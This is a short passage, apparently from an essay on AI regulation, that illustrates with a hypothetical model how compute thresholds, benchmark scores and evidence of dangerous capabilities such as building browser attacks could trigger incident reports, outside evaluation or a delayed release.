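More burdensome duties require stronger evidence. Suppose the hypothetical model that scored 148 points had used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. It would exceed a filter of 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would have to undergo the tests. A 71% chance that it is comparable would be enough to require incident reports and an outside evaluation, but not to delay its release. If the model also built working attacks on a browser, the regulator could delay the release on that evidence, even if the model had scored 140 on the index.
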